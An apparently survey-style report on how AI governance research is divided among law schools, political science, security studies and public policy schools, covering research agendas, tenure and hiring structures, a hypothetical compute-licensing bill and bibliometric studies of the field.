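# AI governance research across law schools, political science, security studies and public policy schools

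## What AI governance research is and how universities divide it

AI governance means the laws, institutions, norms and policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. The term also covers research on them. Much of that research concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The researchers come mainly from law, political science, security studies and public policy. These fields train students differently and hire by different rules, and none has made frontier AI governance a standard specialty.

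Definitions of frontier AI differ. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines it by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or training computation, and includes the agents and robots that companies build on such models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defines it by training runs larger than any before them, which at the time meant about 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps. Regulators can measure whether a model meets a numerical threshold, but the number quickly becomes outdated.

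Matthijs Maas's 2023 literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, adopts a very broad definition of AI governance, "the study and shaping of local and global governance systems" that affect AI. The word "shaping" extends the field to people who draft rules and press for them, as well as people who explain them. Maas chose not to enforce a boundary around the field and included any work that helps answer some of its questions, even histories of other technologies by scholars with no interest in AI. This breadth is more useful to a reader searching for literature than to a hiring committee.

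### What the research asks

If an AI agent does something that neither its developer nor its user intended, and a stranger loses money, it may be unclear who should pay. Under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, liability depends on whether the defendant owed a duty of care, caused the harm and could have foreseen it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) gives the example of a dog owner, who is liable because they should know that dogs bite and how to prevent it. The comparison fits poorly when an AI system acts in ways nobody programmed, and the system itself cannot be liable, which leaves what lawyers call a "responsibility gap". Courts have older doctrines for difficult cases, including strict liability, under which the victim need not prove fault, and vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for what an employee does.

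*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict, limited and exclusive liability for frontier developers in a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Roughly, the developer would owe compensation up to a cap, without proof of fault, and nobody else would owe it. Insurers could then carry part of the cost. But *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that insurance settles who pays, not who was responsible or why. A developer with good insurance and no duty to show that its safeguards work may take more risks.

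Can states verify a limit on training? *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates an international AI agreement into its rules, the institution that enforces them, and the technical means of checking, such as chip tracking and on-site inspection. One approach sets a compute threshold, a quantity of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and inspectors must then account for everything above it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one way to do so:

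1. The inspector's equipment captures all data traffic in and out of a data centre, timestamps it and reduces it to hashes, short codes that change if the data change.
2. The operator declares what work the machines did.
3. On request, the operator shows that the declared work matches the recorded hashes.

The scheme would not find a secret data centre somewhere else. The engineering also leaves open whether a government would admit the inspector, and *How to Catch a GPU* sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. Lawyers and arms-control scholars routinely work on those obstacles. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites work from several fields, including a paper on constitutional limits to the licensing of models, an article from the journal *Science & Global Security* and a paper from a machine-learning workshop.

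In the summer of 2026, the question of which agency should oversee AI developers was actively debated in the United States. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal AI standards office, into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous capabilities, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States.

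Three former officials and policy specialists, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), thought that choosing the regulator's institutional form was the easy part. They worried more about funding, because having companies pay their own examiners resembles how credit-rating agencies were paid before the 2008 crisis. They also asked how the regulator would protect findings that foreign spies would want, and how it would measure danger without a settled science for doing so. The European Union already has the AI Act, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the way it allocates monitoring and enforcement duties can be a poor fit for AI agents.

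Answering any of these questions well requires more than one discipline. A lawyer can say what a statute allows an agency to do, a political scientist can study whether the industry will come to dominate that agency, and a policy analyst can examine whether the agency can find the staff.

### How a department controls a career

An academic career in the United States usually follows the tenure track, a university post that leads to a permanent professorship after a review of several years' work. The department controls most of the steps. It defines the post, normally by naming a subfield, a recognised division of the discipline such as international relations within political science. Its members then read the candidates' publications and choose among them. Department rules at the University of Colorado Boulder treat hiring, reappointment, tenure and promotion as collective decisions of the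 faculty. Deans and provosts keep a formal say, but *Academic disciplines and the economic organization of higher education* observes that peer review by discipline reduces their direct control.

Tenure review shows the arrangement most clearly. According to the University at Albany's *Overview of the Tenure & Promotion Review Process*, the review takes about fifteen months and typically begins in the middle of an assistant professor's fifth year. The candidate and the department assemble a file on research, teaching and service. Scholars at other universities write letters assessing the work, and the department has a lot of influence over who is chosen. Under Santa Clara University's *University Procedures for Departmental Review of Candidates for Tenure and/or Promotion* (2025), the department selects two outside reviewers and gives their names to the dean. The University of Memphis' *Part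 II. Department Policies and Procedures* requires at least one reviewer from the candidate's own list and allows no more than one who has been the candidate's main adviser or a collaborator. Candidates there do not see the letters during the department's review.

Once the letters are in, the department's faculty discuss the case and vote, and the chair adds a recommendation. The file then goes to the university, usually through the school or college. At Albany, a negative vote does not stop the process because every recommendation is advisory to the president. But the department is still the first to judge the evidence, and it has shaped much of it.

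The letters are likely to cause trouble for someone who works on AI governance, because a political science department tends to ask political scientists whether the work matters to political science. If the candidate's best-known paper is a scheme for inspecting data centres, or an article on tort liability in a law journal, those readers may admire it but be unsure how it fits their discipline. A joint appointment in two departments can help, though it requires more negotiation. The University of Oregon's *Department Review for Promotion and/or Tenure* calls for a memorandum for joint appointments, setting out the expectations and how the review will run.

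### Why four possible homes may amount to none

Departments also need to staff their courses. *The Market Model and Growth and Decline of Academic Fields* (Brint et al., 2012) draws on the sociologist Andrew Abbott to describe disciplines as the structures that organise both national academic job markets and undergraduate majors. A political science department needs someone to teach international relations and a law school needs someone to teach contracts, but neither has a comparable need for a course on frontier AI. Faculty in each of the four fields can find the subject interesting and still reasonably consider it another department's job.

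At Albany, for example, political science and public administration share one college, homeland security sits in another with cybersecurity, and the university's list of reviewing schools includes no law school. A specialist in AI governance could plausibly belong to any of these units, but none needs one to cover its existing teaching. A research centre spanning them would not necessarily solve the problem, because interdisciplinary units typically don't control faculty hiring, as the sociologist Jacobs notes in *In Defense of Disciplines* (2014).

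An older argument, made by the social psychologist Donald Campbell in 1969, implies that nobody will study such a subject at all. Campbell compared disciplines to tribes. Each discipline ranks its topics, ambitious scholars work on the top-ranked ones, and topics at the edges are neglected. He drew the disciplines as tight clusters with empty space between them.

Jacobs finds this unpersuasive. Campbell never listed the neglected topics, and he himself describes a discipline as a "hodgepodge" of loosely connected areas, so it is hard to see how a discipline could force everyone towards one centre. Scholars also compete for new and well-funded subjects. Psychologists, economists, sociologists, anthropologists and political scientists have all written at length about education, for example, which suggests that disciplines overlap more than they leave gaps.

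AI governance looks much more like education than like one of Campbell's voids, since people from many fields write about it. But Jacobs's reply concerns which topics get attention, and attention is not employment. A tenured professor of contract law can take up AI liability next month at little risk. A new PhD whose whole record is in AI governance needs a department that wants exactly that record, and overlap between disciplines creates no such obligation. (Education also has its own schools, with their own posts.)

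### The four academic homes

Law schools train lawyers, in the United States mainly through the Juris Doctor (JD), a three-year professional degree that students take after a first degree in another subject. Law professors usually hold a JD too, often with a doctorate in another field. Their expertise covers liability, agency powers and the wording of treaties.

Political science departments teach undergraduates how governments, parties and states behave, and train doctoral students to research these subjects. The usual subfields in America are American politics, comparative politics, political theory and international relations, which covers most work on AI agreements between states. Faculty are expected to have a PhD in political science. In *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore matched the doctorates and posts of 107,039 tenure-track faculty in the United States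 from 2011 to 2023, and found that only 18% of those in political science had a doctorate from another field.

Security studies covers war, deterrence, arms control and intelligence, and prepares people for work in defence ministries, intelligence agencies and think tanks. It can be a subfield, usually of international relations, or a separate programme with its own master's degree. Its professors generally have a PhD, most often in political science or international relations, though they also include historians and physicists. These variations make the field hard to measure. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore's list of 116 fields has no entry for security studies. In international affairs, probably the closest field on the list, 96% of the faculty came from other fields. International affairs employed 489 professors in the data, but only 121 professors anywhere had taken their final degree in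 it.

Public policy schools train civil servants and analysts, mostly through master's degrees in public policy or public administration. They expect professors to have a PhD but are flexible about its subject. In the same data, 81% of public policy faculty and 72% of public administration faculty had doctorates in other fields, with economics among the most common. This flexibility may make the schools well suited to a mixed subject such as AI governance, but the figures can't establish that, because a school that hires an economist may still expect an economist's publications.

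### How the field grew

The first research agendas, including Allan Dafoe's (2018), appeared in the late 2010s. For some years, governments and international organisations seem to have moved faster than scholars. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Tallberg, Erman and colleagues cite an inventory with 154 AI governance initiatives by national authorities and 166 by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, but judge research on global AI governance to be still in its early stages. Research multiplied from 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology familiar. Maas's review that year already required an elaborate taxonomy, and by its own estimate it covered at best about 70% of the work on many questions, partly because so much was unpublished. By 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* could describe frontier AI regulation as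 government policy in the United States, China, the European Union and Britain, though Americans were still arguing a year later over who the regulator should be. Machine-learning researchers were also working on governance by then. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) comes from the second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research, part of a major machine-learning conference in Seoul.

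### What the evidence has to answer

The division between departments may hold governance researchers back, but its existence alone does not show that it does. Showing this would require evidence that they wait longer for a post, fail at tenure more often or leave universities sooner than comparable scholars who work within one discipline.

Any description of the field also depends on who counts as a specialist. A broad definition might include a law professor with a single article on AI liability and a think-tank analyst who has never applied for a university post, which makes the field look large and its careers varied. Counting only professors whose main subject is frontier AI would give a much smaller group, perhaps too small for statistics on careers.

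Most of the available data are American. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore cover only PhD-granting universities in the United States and do not include law. Brint et al. describe discipline-based departments as an American invention that spread slowly to Europe and Asia, so findings about them may not carry over to countries where universities organise posts differently.

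## What each discipline's research agendas ask and which methods they use

Between 2018 and 2024, scholars in political science, public policy and law published several research agendas on AI governance. Each lists the questions its authors considered most worth answering, and some also discuss how to answer them. The authors' methods mostly vary by discipline, but their disagreements about what the main problem is do not.

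### Future dangers or present uses

Dafoe (2018) wrote *AI Governance* for readers who already gave priority to extreme risks, including many in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He asks what governments and a leading AI laboratory should do if the laboratory expects to develop superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber operations and persuasion within 6 to 24 months. He is particularly worried about four outcomes: dictatorships that surveillance and autonomous weapons make very hard to overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman systems that do not share human values, and competition so intense that people keep giving up what they care about to avoid falling behind.

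Dafoe compares the research to planning a new city. Work on the "technical landscape" resembles studying the price and strength of steel, because it establishes what AI could do and when. "AI politics" covers the developers, residents and businesses with conflicting plans, and "ideal governance" is the master plan they might agree on if they cooperated. He admits that this last part is the least developed. The agenda has no separate headings for courts, liability or the powers of agencies.

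In *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, Arbel, Copus and colleagues (2024) start from similar fears, including AI-assisted bioterrorism, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and unintended harm from autonomous systems. The eight legal scholars published their list of questions after an August 2023 workshop at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, and they argue for "AI safety law" as a field of scholarship. The list has ten general questions and 54 more under eleven headings, most of them familiar law-school subjects. They ask, for example, whether AI companies would break antitrust law if they agreed to pause development, and whether the government would owe the owner compensation if it shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

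Some scholars argue that lawyers already know a version of the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Lawyers know it as the principal–agent problem, in which one person acts for another but has different interests and often better information. Much of contract and company law tries to manage the consequences.

Tallberg and colleagues start instead from existing rules and negotiations, which they want researchers to map. The mapping would show whether each rule covers all AI or a single application, is binding, was written by a state or a private body, applies to military uses, and is coordinated with the others by a central institution. On the evidence available to them, Tallberg and colleagues judged global AI governance to be a "regime complex", a set of overlapping arrangements with no central authority.

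Tallberg and colleagues also want researchers to judge whether AI governance arrangements are just and democratic, in both procedure and outcome. For example, an international body could consult everyone its rules affect and still leave workers who lose their jobs to AI without a share of the gains. They place Dafoe among the many scholars who start with a danger or a benefit and look for governance that would manage it. They think this approach can overlook how rules are made and who has a say in them.

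The group most sceptical about planning for future systems came from public policy. *Governing AI* (Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues, 2022), the introduction to a special issue of the *Journal of European Public Policy*, compares governing AI to herding cats because the technology learns and adapts on its own, increasingly faster than people can. It also reports the view of two contributors, Mark Nitzberg and John Zysman, that it was premature to worry about governing AI with human-level general intelligence. The essay appeared in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT, and progress since then has made that view hard to defend.

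Their main proposal does not depend on it, however. They suggest that governments regulate what people do with AI and leave the technology itself freer. For example, strict limits on health data protect patients from insurers but slow research into rare diseases. A government could loosen the limits and forbid insurers to reject people because of their health.

Maas's review, *Advanced AI Governance*, can include all of this work because it groups research by purpose: clarifying the problem, identifying who could act and with what powers, or proposing policies. A legal article and a model of an arms race can therefore appear under the same heading. Maas found that the literature on the nature of the problem was better organised than the literature on concrete proposals, which is a weakness in a field that defines itself partly by "shaping" governance.

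### What each agenda counts as research

Dafoe's list of methods for studying AI politics includes mathematical and informal theory, historical and contemporary case studies, statistics, scenario planning, and close contact with the people involved. Most of these are standard in political science. His reading list is less standard, mixing articles from *International Security* and *International Organization* with machine-learning papers, blog posts, unpublished drafts and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

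Dafoe, then an assistant professor of political science at Yale, was frustrated that his discipline contributed so little to AI governance. Political scientists have long studied how to design institutions that resist tyrants and oppressive majorities. Dafoe urged AI governance researchers to learn from them and recruit them "rather than trying to reinvent good governance", but found that hardly anyone had applied this knowledge to AI. In his talk *Governing the AI Revolution*, he said that the work had to draw on all of social science and policy expertise. The gap soon narrowed, at least in international relations. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) cites research on how control over data and computing power strengthens states and companies, and on the problems this creates for human rights and regulation.

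By 2023, Tallberg and colleagues had a different complaint. Scholars were writing about global AI governance, but mostly to describe it or recommend policies, and few tried to explain why it took the form it did. They propose to use the standard theories of international relations, which can be seen at work on a single case, the European Union's AI Act:

- A theory based on power would say that the EU is using the size of its market to set a standard that other countries end up following, as it did with data protection.
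- A theory based on interests would look for a problem that states can't solve alone, such as uncertainty about whether others will keep their promises, and ask whether the rules fit that problem.
- A theory based on ideas would look at campaigners, such as the civil society groups that pressed for fundamental rights in EU policy on AI.

Scholars doing this kind of research can use AI as a new case to improve a general theory. Their work is recognisably political science, which should help them in a political science department, but an official who needs to write a rule next month may learn little from it. Tallberg and colleagues also set aside two literatures they consider relevant, on the political economy of cooperation and on science and technology in society.

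Arbel and colleagues say almost nothing about method, probably because their readers don't need them to. A law professor who wonders whether an emergency shutdown requires compensation knows to read the Fifth Amendment and the cases on it. This is doctrinal legal research, which uses statutes, cases and legal principles to work out what the law is or should be. It does not suit every question on their list. "How can regulatory capture be mitigated or avoided?" is partly a question about how officials and companies behave, and "What tax incentives can be used to encourage safety research?" is partly a question for economists. Arbel and colleagues do not say where a law professor should find evidence to answer these questions.

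The studies in Büthe and colleagues' special issue were already complete, so their methods are easier to judge. Sönke Ehret ran a conjoint survey experiment in Chile, China, Germany, India and Britain. Respondents repeatedly compared two algorithms with specified features, chose which one the government should prohibit, and rated each on a seven-point scale. They were keener to prohibit an algorithm if it carried a higher risk of unemployment, and less keen if it created jobs in the wider economy. They also disliked algorithms that collected data without consent or made decisions that even experts could not explain. Ethical considerations mattered more than economic ones only in Germany and Britain. The respondents had opted in and were disproportionately young and educated, so the results are more reliable for comparing countries than for estimating public opinion in each one.

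Other contributors compared national AI strategies, studied companies' attempts to influence regulation, and built an index of how flexibly South Korea and Britain regulate self-driving vehicles. Büthe and colleagues concede in a note that they cannot draw joint policy conclusions because the articles differ too much in subject, theory and method.

Maas avoids this difficulty by not attempting a synthesis. His section on when advanced AI might arrive covers philosophical arguments, economic history, expert surveys and interest rates, which would presumably reflect it if investors expected explosive growth soon. His review is an excellent guide to what evidence exists, but he does not rank that evidence by strength, so readers have to decide for themselves how much weight to give interest rates relative to surveys.

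### Political science takes up AI

The American Political Science Association (APSA) set up a task force on AI in autumn 2025, co-chaired by Taeku Lee, Nathaniel Persily and Joshua Tucker. According to APSA (2026), its report should provide a foundation for the empirical study of how AI affects politics and governance. Nearly 60 scholars produced the twelve chapters of APSA's *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science* (2026). Drafts came out in spring 2026, and Cambridge University Press plans to publish the book in January 2027.

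Little of the volume appears to be mainly about governing AI. The *Introduction* (2026) lists seven areas that AI will affect: democracy, public administration, national security, international relations, the labour market, public opinion and the information ecosystem. It adds political science research and teaching. The publisher's description, APSA (2027), names ten topics, from political campaigns to racial and gender politics, but not AI regulation. These lists don't show how much of the volume covers regulation, which could easily come up in the chapters on policymaking and national security. Several chapters also discuss the power of a small number of AI companies, which is directly relevant to regulation.

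The book's central argument is that AI's political effects depend on rules, institutions and political choices as well as on what the technology can do. Regulation is therefore one of the causes in this argument. For example, a scholar could use a country's AI law to explain how many AI-generated advertisements its voters see. Explaining where the law came from, or working out what it should contain, is a different project.

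The chapter on teaching has even less to do with frontier AI. *Teaching and Learning Political Science in the Era of AI* draws on faculty surveys and 42 scholarly papers, and finds that most instructors are sceptical of AI tools but think students must learn to deal with them. It covers topics such as cheating and redesigning assignments. Any department could follow its advice without hiring a specialist in AI governance.

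APSA's 2025 research group on the international politics of AI is much closer in subject to the agendas of Dafoe and of Tallberg and colleagues. Still, the task force suggests that Dafoe's complaint needs rewording more than withdrawing. Political scientists now give AI a great deal of attention, but much of it is focused on how AI affects politics.

### One proposal in four fields

The disciplines' methods are easier to compare when they are applied to the same question. Suppose Congress is debating a bill that would require AI developers to get a federal licence for any training run that uses more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

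Michael Veale, who works on law and computing at University College London, told Hendrix (2023), in *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, that "licence" can mean a company's terms for using its software, a contract attached to a downloaded model, or a state's permission to do something. State permission also varies in strictness. As Veale described it, the EU's proposed AI Act mostly let companies fill in the forms and certify themselves. Makers of some medical devices pay private bodies to check them, while a drug company has to wait for a public agency's approval. This section assumes that the bill follows the drug model.

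**The doctrinal lawyer** would write an article on whether the bill is constitutional and how Congress should word it. Arbel and colleagues ask whether frontier models should need a licence, and most of the article's sections would address other questions they raise. The lawyer would ask whether the First Amendment, which protects speech, limits the government's power to stop someone from producing a model. If an agency later lowered the threshold, courts might apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. If California passed the law instead, the lawyer would consider the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state laws that burden trade between states. A developer that lost its licence halfway through a training run might demand compensation.

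Legal scholars support a claim with an argument that a judge could adopt. They read the constitutional text and the leading cases, look for the closest comparison, perhaps the licensing of medicines or nuclear plants, and respond to the precedents on the other side. No experiment could refute the resulting argument, though a court may eventually reject it.

The article would probably rely on engineers' claim that models above the threshold are more dangerous, without testing that claim. This could weaken even its legal argument, because courts often weigh a restriction on speech against the government's reasons for imposing it.

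**The political scientist** would be more interested in why the bill exists and who wants it. In Büthe and colleagues' special issue, Graeme Auld and co-authors found that companies had moved from trying to fend off government rules on AI to trying to influence them. A large developer might welcome a licence that smaller rivals can't afford, or politicians might be responding to voters alarmed by an accident.

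A political scientist studying whether large companies or public alarm shaped an AI bill needs evidence that one explanation predicts and the other does not. If large companies shaped the bill, its exemptions should match their requests, and successive drafts should change after their meetings with legislators. If public alarm did, the bill's timing should follow accidents and opinion polls. Interviews, lobbying records and comparisons with other countries would all help.

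When Veale spoke to Hendrix in 2023, no government had introduced drug-style approval for AI, so a political scientist would have too few cases to study and would have to borrow some from other industries. The study would also offer little guidance on drafting the bill, and Congress might have voted by the time it appeared.

A political theorist in the same department could follow Tallberg and colleagues' normative programme and ask whether foreigners affected by an American licensing decision should have any say in it. Lobbying data would not answer that question, so the theorist would have to defend a principle about who is entitled to a say and show what it implies for the licensing agency.

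**The security scholar** would ask what happens if China does not adopt the same rule. Dafoe says it is plausible that a technology race becomes more dangerous as the leader's advantage shrinks. If so, a licence that delays American developers could make the race more dangerous. But he asks whether this is robust, and cites a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the competitors are far apart. The conclusion depends a good deal on how the modeller sets up the race.

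The scholar might then design an international version of the licence. Dafoe describes four possible agencies, each stronger than the last:

1. An agency sets safety standards, so that everyone knows what compliance means.
2. It also checks compliance and rules on violations, after which states may impose sanctions.
3. It has enough power to enforce the rules itself.
4. It controls the dangerous technology, as the planners of an Atomic Development Authority once intended for nuclear materials.

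The evidence would come from formal models, technical demonstrations that inspectors can detect a violation, and the history of arms control, though the history is rarely conclusive. Tallberg and colleagues cite a study of nuclear arms control by Maas, who concludes that international institutions could slow the spread of military AI. They also cite a study by Zaidi and Dafoe of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe emphasise how mistrust between states hinders international control. The two conclusions are compatible, but a negotiator would find Maas's much more encouraging.

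A security scholar may treat the United States as a single actor and so skip domestic questions, such as which agency would issue a licence and whether a court would block it. The scholar would probably also leave out harms from smaller models, including discrimination.

A policy analyst would compare the licence with alternatives such as compulsory registration, disclosure, or regulating particular uses, which Büthe and colleagues prefer. The analyst would usually judge each option on cost, effectiveness and whether an agency could find the staff. A central question would be whether the compute threshold is a good indicator of danger.

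Dafoe's appendix on forecasting contains a useful test for this, although he wrote it for predictions about AI progress. Let *E* mean that a training run produces a dangerous model and *Y* that the run crosses the threshold. A good indicator has both P(*Y* | *E*) and P(not *Y* | not *E*) close to 1, so that nearly all dangerous runs cross the threshold and nearly all harmless ones stay below it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of the next 100 large runs would produce a dangerous model, and that 8 of these cross the threshold along with 18 harmless runs. Both probabilities are then 0.8, but only 8 of the 26 licence applications, about 31%, would concern a dangerous model, and two dangerous models would need no licence.

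The threshold could also become less accurate over time. In a footnote, Dafoe models progress as the minimum of several inputs. If the inputs are computing power *C*, data *D* and algorithms *A*, then

progress = min(*C*, *D*, *A*).

With *C* and *D* at 1 and *A* at 0, progress is 0. If a discovery raises *A* to 1, progress also rises to 1 without anyone using more computing power. Real AI development is much messier, but the example illustrates how a licence that depends on *C* alone could miss a sudden advance.

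A policy analyst would also look for side effects. Büthe and colleagues repeat an example from the political scientist Robert Jervis. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, the US government required new tankers using American ports to have double hulls. Shipping companies or their captains then sailed faster and took more chances, which cancelled most of the expected environmental benefit. A licensed AI developer might similarly feel entitled to take more risks after release, and its customers might check its products less carefully.

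For the analyst, proof means showing that the licence would probably achieve more than the alternatives at an acceptable cost. This is hard for catastrophes that have never happened, because there is no record from which to estimate how many the licence would prevent. The analyst may also end up recommending an option that Congress will never choose or that courts would strike down.

### Whether the fields talk past one another

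The four studies of the licence would not contradict each other, because a bill can at once be constitutional, serve the interests of large companies, weaken the American lead and cost less than the alternatives. The question is whether researchers who establish one of these points consider the others.

The agendas suggest that at least some researchers work across disciplines. Tallberg and colleagues are five political scientists and one member of a law faculty. They write that AI law can develop through new readings of old rules, additions to them, or new frameworks. Their example of an addition is the 2015 amendment that brought automated vehicles into the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The herding-cats essay has a professor of international relations, a legal scholar and a business ethicist among its authors. *Architectures of Global AI Governance* would be another case, though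 it is a synthesis of subjects if not of disciplines.

That book combines technology law, research on global governance, and history.

*AI and Global Governance*, by Veale, Matus and Gorwa, reviews ethics councils, industry rules, contracts, technical standards, treaties and domestic laws with effects abroad. Veale works on law and computing, Gorwa works on global regulation, and Matus trained as a chemist before moving into science policy.

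Veale gave Hendrix an example that needs both legal and political knowledge. Some developers release models under licences that forbid certain uses, such as border control. Normally only the rights holder, or someone it appoints, can enforce such a licence. If the Linux Foundation released a model on these terms and the US immigration agency broke them, the foundation would have to sue, because a campaign group could not sue in its place. A lawyer can explain who has the right to sue, but guessing whether they will takes some knowledge of organisations and politics.

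These authors disagree most sharply about what to govern. Veale thinks a focus on models misses most of the risk, which comes from how organisations use AI and depend on the companies that supply it. On this point he is closer to Büthe and colleagues than to his fellow lawyers Arbel and colleagues, who share many of the political scientist Dafoe's concerns. Each side already includes both lawyers and political scientists, so better communication between the two disciplines would not resolve the dispute.

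This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that researchers in these fields talk past one another, but it comes from a few papers. People who write surveys across several fields are unusually willing to read outside their own, so citation counts are a better guide to what other researchers read.

There is also a good case for keeping the methods separate, because specialists know where work in their own discipline tends to go wrong. A survey researcher will ask how Ehret recruited his respondents, and a constitutional lawyer will notice a missing precedent, but few reviewers could check both in the same article. Büthe and colleagues warn that vague definitions of AI lead to "concept stretching", in which scholars apply a term to so many things that their findings can no longer be combined. This risk is especially high in a field that borrows from many disciplines.

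Even careful work within each discipline can produce an unsound answer to the joint question. The lawyer's argument for the licence relies partly on the policy analyst's evidence of danger, and the policy analyst needs the security scholar's view of whether developers would move abroad. If each discipline assumes convenient answers from the others, four rigorous studies can support a bad bill. Someone has to check that the assumptions match, but it is unclear which department would reward that work.

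The agendas record what their writers hoped people would study. They do not show who took up the questions or what became of them. Dafoe advises researchers to choose questions that are important, tractable and neglected, and that suit their skills and interests, but he does not discuss whether a hiring committee would value the results.

The people who write these agendas are also an unrepresentative group. Most of the eight who signed the legal agenda are law professors. Scholars who tried to build a career on these questions but couldn't find a post are much less likely to have written an agenda.

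## What publication records show about the division

Unlike research agendas, publication records show what researchers published, whom they wrote with and whose work they cited. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of such records, can cover thousands of papers, but every count depends on decisions about what to include.

### How researchers count a field

A typical study has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a database. Web of Science, a subscription service, indexes a selection of established journals, books and conference proceedings. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of more than 200 million works, also holds dissertations and many preprints, papers that authors post online before peer review or without it.
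2. They choose search terms, and often read titles and abstracts to remove irrelevant results.
3. They assign each paper to a field by its journal, its text, its references or its authors.
4. They count papers per journal, authors who write together, or citations between fields.

Suppose a law professor and a political scientist publish a law review article about who should inspect AI developers. Web of Science may not index that law review. Even if it does, a search for "artificial intelligence" and "governance" will miss the article if it uses the phrase "oversight of machine learning" instead. A study that classifies papers by journal will count the article as law and won't record the collaboration, while one that classifies papers by their authors' fields will count it as joint work between law and political science.

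Over 600 tenured law professors at 25 law schools published almost 3,000 articles outside law journals between 2012 and 2018, according to *Total Scholarly Impact*. A study that assigns papers to disciplines by journal would count a law professor's article in a political science journal as political science. If the article cited political scientists, the study would count those citations as within political science rather than from law to political science.

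### What a search for AI governance finds

Two 2025 studies with "AI governance" in their titles cover largely different literatures. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counts papers by universities and companies on the safety and reliability of generative AI. Most of the companies' papers are about testing models and aligning them with human intentions, and few are about policy.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*, built their search around the kinds of AI system that the Act prohibits or treats as high-risk. In October 2024 they found over 220,000 papers on AI in Web of Science, of which about 6,000 also mentioned governance or regulation. Adding search terms for each kind of system, such as "facial recognition" or "border control", left 1,048 results. After reading titles and abstracts and removing duplicates, they had 510 papers.

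More than a third of these papers, 186, concerned education. Part of the reason may be that the search word "regulation" would also match "self-regulated learning", a term from educational psychology for students managing their own study. That term and "self-regulation" were both among the most common author keywords, so some of the papers may have little to do with governing AI.

The search terms also made some subjects almost impossible to find. Kim and colleagues observe that academic work on military AI is relatively lacking, but none of their terms referred to weapons or war, because they took the terms from a law that doesn't cover military uses. A security scholar's article on autonomous weapons would have appeared only by chance. Kim and colleagues also had no category for general-purpose models, although the final version of that law has rules for them, so their 510 papers are a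 poor sample of research on frontier AI.

*Sustainability* published 14 of the 510 papers (2.7%), more than any other journal. *Computer Law & Security Review* followed with 12 (2.4%). The fourteen most frequent journals together published only 87, about 17%. They included five education journals but none devoted to political science, international relations or security studies.

Kim and colleagues take this spread as a sign that research is under way in many disciplines. That seems right, but the spread does not show whether the disciplines are connected. It could look the same whether researchers read each other's work closely or ignored it.

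A small share for the leading journal is also quite normal. In *Exploring the Rule of Law in Academic Discourse*, Kantorowicz and González-Bustamante collected 10,745 documents that mentioned "rule of law" in the title, abstract or keywords. The leading source, the *Hague Journal on the Rule of Law*, published 216 of them, or 2.0%. The rule of law is a much older subject with its own specialist journal, so the 2.7% figure for AI governance is weak evidence that the field lacks a home. The figure does suggest that a hiring committee can't identify the field's researchers from one or two journals.

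### One field in two databases

The rule for assigning papers to fields can matter even more than the search terms. Cheng and Schintler (2026) tested this in *When AI Classifies* on research about AI in public administration, the study of how governments run agencies and services. They collected the field's English-language records from 1980 to 2026, which came to 152,697 in Web of Science and 246,246 in OpenAlex.

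Web of Science assigns whole journals to fields, so an article counts as public administration if its journal does. OpenAlex classifies each work separately. Its software groups works into topics by their citations, and a language model names each topic from the titles and abstracts of 100 representative papers. An article about AI in a welfare office could therefore count as public administration in one database and computer science in the other.

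Cheng and Schintler then searched these records for AI research in five ways. They measured the overlap by comparing publications that had a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code for matching the same work across databases.

| How they found AI papers | Papers | With a DOI | Shared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science: titles, abstracts, authors' keywords | 959 | 923 | – |
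| Web of Science: keywords generated from cited references | 133 | 125 | 79 |
| OpenAlex: titles and abstracts | 204 | 189 | 8 |
| OpenAlex: concepts assigned by software | 494 | 282 | 2 |
| OpenAlex: keywords assigned by software | 387 | 235 | 2 |

The most surprising result is in the third row, where Cheng and Schintler's searches of the two databases had only eight publications in common. They searched titles and abstracts in both with much the same vocabulary, so most of the difference must come from which works each database holds and which of them it assigns to public administration. The Web of Science results were concentrated in journals and conferences on public administration, policy and digital government, while the equivalent OpenAlex search returned many articles from social work journals.

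The field's history also appears different depending on the database. Half of the 959 papers in the first row date from 2024 or later, which suggests that the field took off after ChatGPT. The papers identified through OpenAlex's concepts have a median publication year of 2011, and their number grew steadily over four decades.

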